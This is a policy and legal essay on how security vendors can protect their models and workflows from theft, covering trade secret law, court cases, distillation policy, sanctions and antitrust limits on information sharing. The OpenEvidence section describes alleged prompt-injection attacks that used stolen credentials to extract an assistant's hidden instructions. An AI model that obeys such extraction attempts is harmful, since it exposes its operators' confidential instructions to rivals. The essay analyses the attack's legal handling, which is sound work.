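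How much protection stored models and workflows need depends on who would steal them. Fxmsp asked about $300,000 for what it said was material from three antivirus companies. At that price, a criminal reselling a small vendor's code would lose money on an operation that cost close to $1 million, the upper limit for the third grade of attacker. Good level 2 security, with a few measures from higher levels, might therefore be enough to make theft for resale unprofitable.

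A state might spend more on theft than the vendor can match, particularly if it wanted to reach the vendor's customers. The vendor can limit what a state would find by keeping less data. It could leave case records in each customer's own account, delete its support notes once a problem is solved, and train its models on records without names or network addresses. It would lose some material that might have improved its product, and its engineers would occasionally have to ask customers for the same information again.

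## What can courts and governments do?

The owner of a stolen security workflow can sue, and a government can prosecute the thief or impose sanctions. Under US law, an owner has a strong case against an employee who takes files to a rival, and a weaker one against a customer who copies a model by querying it. Lawsuits and sanctions have little effect on a foreign spy agency.

### Three ways to lose a secret

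A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in US federal courts when someone acquires such information by improper means, or uses or reveals it despite a duty to keep it secret. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of that duty.

Information doesn't qualify as a trade secret if competitors could readily work it out by proper means, and an owner can have trouble on this point even when the theft looks blatant. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict* describes how former engineers of Comet Technologies took thousands of confidential files to XP Power and helped it develop competing designs in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million. Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden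 of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict* reports that an appeals court threw out the award in July 2026 and ordered a new trial because the jury had received the wrong instruction about which side had to prove whether the information could be readily worked out.

The table applies these rules to three people who might take part of a security workflow.

| Who takes what | Is it secret? | Did they use improper means? | What a contract adds |
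|---|---|---|---|
| An employee copies a playbook | Probably, if few people could open it | Yes | A written duty of confidentiality |
| A customer extracts an agent's instructions | Doubtful, if the agent repeats them to anyone | Yes with a false login; otherwise unsettled | A ban on extraction |
| A rival trains a model on purchased answers | Not the individual answers | Probably not, unless it used fraudulent accounts | A ban on training competing models |

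An employee who copies a playbook has broken a duty to the employer, so most of the argument would be about whether the playbook is a trade secret. A particular combination of steps, thresholds and contacts can be secret even if some of the steps, such as resetting a stolen password, are common knowledge. A vendor that sells incident response can easily show that its playbooks have commercial value. A hospital, which doesn't sell its playbooks, would have to argue that their value lies in keeping intruders out. No employer owns an analyst's general skill, and a former employee may investigate alerts in the same way at the next job without using confidential details.

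A vendor suing a customer who extracted its agent's instructions would first have to show that the instructions were secret and that it had tried to keep them secret. That is difficult if the agent repeats them to any customer who asks cleverly. A customer who used someone else's login has probably committed misrepresentation, but it is unsettled whether clever questions alone count as improper means.

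A rival that trains its model on purchased answers has the best defence, because the vendor sold it the answers and it never saw the weights. But the number of answers may matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's public website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be improper, even though anyone could request a single quote. A vendor could argue the same about millions of answers from its model. The comparison isn't exact, because the quotes came from a secret database and the program copied much of it, while a model trained on answers only imitates the behaviour of the vendor's model.

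### Why studying a product is often lawful

Reverse engineering means working out how a product works by examining or testing it, and the 2016 act expressly treats it as a proper way to learn a trade secret. Trade secret law punishes dishonest taking but doesn't give one company sole use of an idea. An inventor who wants sole use can apply for a patent, which requires publishing the invention and normally expires after 20 years. If owners could stop buyers from examining a product, they would get much of the benefit of a patent with no time limit and without publishing the invention.

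A company that buys Cortex XDR and reads its rules may therefore have a good defence to a trade secret claim. But licences for security products often forbid this, so the vendor could sue for breach of contract. Language-model companies commonly ban customers from using answers to train competing models, which gives them a claim against a rival that does so, even if it bought access honestly.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so if the customer passes the extracted rules to someone else, the vendor may have no contract claim against that person. Damages normally cover only the loss the vendor can prove, with nothing added to punish the customer. The vendor also has to find the real company behind the account, which is hard when the customer used a reseller and a false name.

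Copyright protects the wording of a playbook and the code of a harness, but not the method behind them, so a rival can read the code and write its own version. US copyright also requires a human author, so protection is doubtful for weights, which a training program calculates, and for text that a model writes. A patent might cover a way of dividing an investigation among several agents, but US courts often reject patents on abstract ideas carried out by a computer. Attackers could also read the published patent, and the vendor might never find out that a rival was using the method on private servers.

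EU law is broadly similar. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a secret in much the same way and permits people to observe, study and test a product they obtained lawfully, though a contract can sometimes limit this. A separate directive on software lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program study how it behaves when run, and a contract can't take that right away. That right would help a researcher testing an installed antivirus product more than a customer questioning an agent on the vendor's servers. The EU also has a database right, which US law lacks. It may protect a vendor's investment in collecting and checking a large set of labelled files.

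### Proofpoint and a rival's email filter

The court case closest to the theft of a security workflow involves Proofpoint, whose email filter had exposed its scores in 2019. Proofpoint sued its French rival Vade Secure and Vade's chief technology officer, Olivier Lemarié, who had worked at Cloudmark, an email security company affiliated with Proofpoint, before joining Vade in 2017. According to Channel Futures' *Jury*, Proofpoint said several Vade products, including a filter for Microsoft 365, contained Proofpoint's secrets and source code.

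In 2021, a jury found that Vade and Lemarié had misappropriated most of the trade secrets at issue, and that Vade had done so wilfully and maliciously. The Ninth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, records an award of about $13.5 million for Vade's gains (unjust enrichment) and nothing for Proofpoint's actual loss. The jury also held Lemarié liable for copyright infringement and breach of his employment agreement, but he later avoided a $480,000 contract award (Law360's *Proofpoint, Inc. et al v. Vade Secure, Incorporated et al*).

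Proofpoint asked for exemplary damages, an extra sum that punishes deliberate theft, but the trial judge refused. She also refused to make the losing side pay Proofpoint's legal fees, finding the evidence of wilfulness minimal "at best". On 30 August 2024, the appeals court upheld the refusal of exemplary damages, so the award stayed at about $13.5 million.

Those refusals matter because an award for unjust enrichment only takes back the gain. A vendor that expects to gain $13.5 million from a theft, with a 25% chance of losing a lawsuit for the same amount, would still expect to make about $10 million before legal fees and lost customers. The 2016 act allows exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary award, which would raise the total to $40.5 million. The theft would then lose money on average if the chance of losing in court were above one in three.

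Some owners do get the maximum damages. According to the Fifth Circuit (2025), a trial court ordered Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) to pay the software company CSC $56 million plus $112 million in exemplary damages. The court also barred TCS from using the version of its platform that it had developed with CSC's secrets. TCS appealed. For a security vendor, such a ban could matter more than the money, because it would keep a competing product off the market. But the rival's engineers would still know which experiments had failed, and the ban would come too late if the case took as long as Proofpoint's, which lasted five years, including the appeal.

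### OpenEvidence and the hidden instructions

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical in February 2025. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks (inputs designed to make a model disregard its instructions) to extract the assistant's hidden instructions and build a "copycat" product. The claims included trade secret theft, computer fraud, breach of contract and bypassing copyright protections.

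Pathway replied that questioning a public service was lawful reverse engineering, as JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* explains. Pathway also said the instructions weren't secret, since anyone could have asked for them. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* likens this to the argument that a company can't keep hardware secret if anyone can buy it and take it apart.

The comparison leaves out the allegation about the credentials. An ordinary buyer of hardware doesn't have to pose as a doctor, as Pathway allegedly did to use the assistant. The court never decided the point, because OpenEvidence filed a new complaint in August 2025 that dropped the trade secret and copyright claims and kept the contract claim.

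In October, OpenEvidence withdrew its whole case against Pathway, reserving the right to sue again, so the case ended without a ruling or a remedy. Doximity had bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in its separate suit against Doximity (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)). OpenEvidence then settled with a third company, Veracity Health, which left only the Doximity case as of November 2025.

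A vendor whose triage agent revealed its instructions would face the same defence. The vendor's case would be stronger if only identified customers could use the agent, each had agreed to keep what they learned confidential, and the vendor blocked known methods of extracting the instructions. Offering a free public trial would weaken the case considerably.

### Linwei Ding and the missing state

The prosecution of former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows how hard it can be to prove that someone stole for a government. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) describes how he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, which proposed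 to train large AI models. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned.

In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft will do so. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of either, but let the theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

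Prosecutors showed that Ding had applied to a Chinese government-sponsored talent programme and cited China's AI policies to investors. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at the trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government or indicated that Ding intended to give officials the secrets.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing his acquittal on espionage.

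An engineer who took a security vendor's harness or labelled data could face the same theft charges. Prosecutors would not need to show where the files ended up. To prove espionage, they would need much more evidence, such as messages or payments, which a competent spy agency would try not to leave. The company also has to notice the copying. Google did, but the files had been outside its control for many months by the time of Ding's arrest in March 2024.

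### NSTM-4

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent US government departments NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. In it, he accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memorandum acknowledged that the copies don't fully match the originals, but said they perform comparably on selected tests at lower cost.

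The government committed to telling American AI companies who was copying their models and how, helping the companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. None of these commitments imposed a penalty. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) called for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on copiers' access to advanced chips.

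Governments have been quicker to help companies than to punish those who steal from them. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, partly to protect against "malicious distillation attacks". Officials may share intelligence, help to vet staff and run simulated attacks. A small security vendor can use the advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September, but it is unlikely to get the direct help that OpenAI or Anthropic might, because the partnerships are for the country's most advanced AI technologies.

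### Blacklists, sanctions and chips

The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the government would have 180 days to identify groups that had extracted American models and those that supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers and decide whether to put them on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts what American companies may sell them. The president could also choose to freeze their property. The bill still had to pass both houses of Congress.

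Just Security argues that this discretion gives the president something to bargain with. The threat works only if the companies believe it, and so far they have reasons to doubt it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the United States had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

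The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, provides for US sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker called Operation Zero. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says an employee of an American defence contractor stole eight methods of exploiting unfixed software flaws, and that the broker advertises to customers including the Russian government. The case resembles the theft of a security team's records of unfixed flaws, and sanctions can't make a buyer give up an attack method it has already learned.

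In October, the State Department used the same law to sanction Ding's company, Zhisuan; the startup programme MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The government did not have to prove that Ding had worked for China. The sanctions may make other investors more careful about founders who offer to reproduce a former employer's technology.

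China rejects the accusations. Its embassy and foreign ministry called the April memorandum slander (Particle News' *White House Says China-Linked Groups Copied US AI Models at Industrial Scale*). After the October sanctions, its commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" and said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

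Without China's cooperation, American prosecutors have little power over organisations there. On 13 July 2026, the Justice Department permanently dropped an economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, 2026). Prosecutors have even less power over a spy agency than over a company, because it doesn't need American investors and won't appear in a US court.

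Chip restrictions can affect a foreign developer that copies models, even if it refuses to cooperate. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the restrictions slow honest research as much as copying, and they don't stop anyone from copying a malware detector, which can be small enough to train on an ordinary computer.

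### What rivals may tell each other

Companies could recognise a copying campaign sooner if they shared information, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that AI companies were sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what the law allowed. A court would probably weigh the benefits of an exchange against any harm to competition, and Just Security expects narrow exchanges of security information to pass that test. Unless the guidance becomes clearer, cautious company lawyers may still delay them.

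Companies had the same antitrust concerns about sharing ordinary cyber security information. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

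That exemption may not cover distillation in any case. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and someone who distils a model through a paid account may have done nothing else. Using stolen logins or attacking encrypted reasoning fits the definition better. An article in Just Security proposes that the two agencies issue a new statement about AI, followed by an exemption in law.

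Until then, a company's risk depends heavily on what it shares. Sharing a list of network addresses, payment details and prompt patterns linked to fraudulent accounts is relatively safe. Discussing prices, or agreeing as a group to stop serving a particular reseller, is much riskier. Each company can use the shared list to decide for itself whom to block.

### Rules that would catch honest researchers

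A broad ban on distillation would restrict many people who aren't stealing anything. CNAS points out that Black Forest Labs distilled its own image model into smaller versions, that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation, and that the Allen Institute for AI used the technique for its open model Olmo 3. A security team might also use distillation to make a small model that sorts alerts without sending them outside the company.

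The administration accepts in principle that some distillation is legitimate. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July Kratsios called legitimate distillation "vital" to open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying of American technology. Heavy sanctions could still affect bystanders. Just Security notes that freezing a Chinese laboratory's property would raise hard questions for American companies that had built products on its open-weight models. During a live attack, Hugging Face relied on a model from Z.AI, one of the companies that US agencies accuse of distillation.

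Security research is even easier to ban by accident, because researchers often use the same methods as thieves. Skylight Cyber ran Cylance's model outside the product, InfoGuard decrypted Cortex's rules, and Yang and colleagues trained copies of 11 antivirus products. A general ban on model extraction could cover all three. If such a ban had prevented this work, customers would have had to rely on vendors to report weaknesses in their own products.

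CNAS uses a narrower definition of adversarial distillation, which requires large-scale extraction, unauthorised access, and an intention to develop models for a foreign adversary or entities under its control. This would exclude most security research. It would also exclude an American company that copied a domestic rival, though trade secret and contract law would still apply. A similar rule without the foreign element would depend heavily on what "unauthorised" means. If it meant any use that breaks a vendor's terms, a vendor could outlaw independent tests of its own product by adding a sentence to its licence. An exemption for good-faith security testing would prevent that if vendors couldn't override it by contract.
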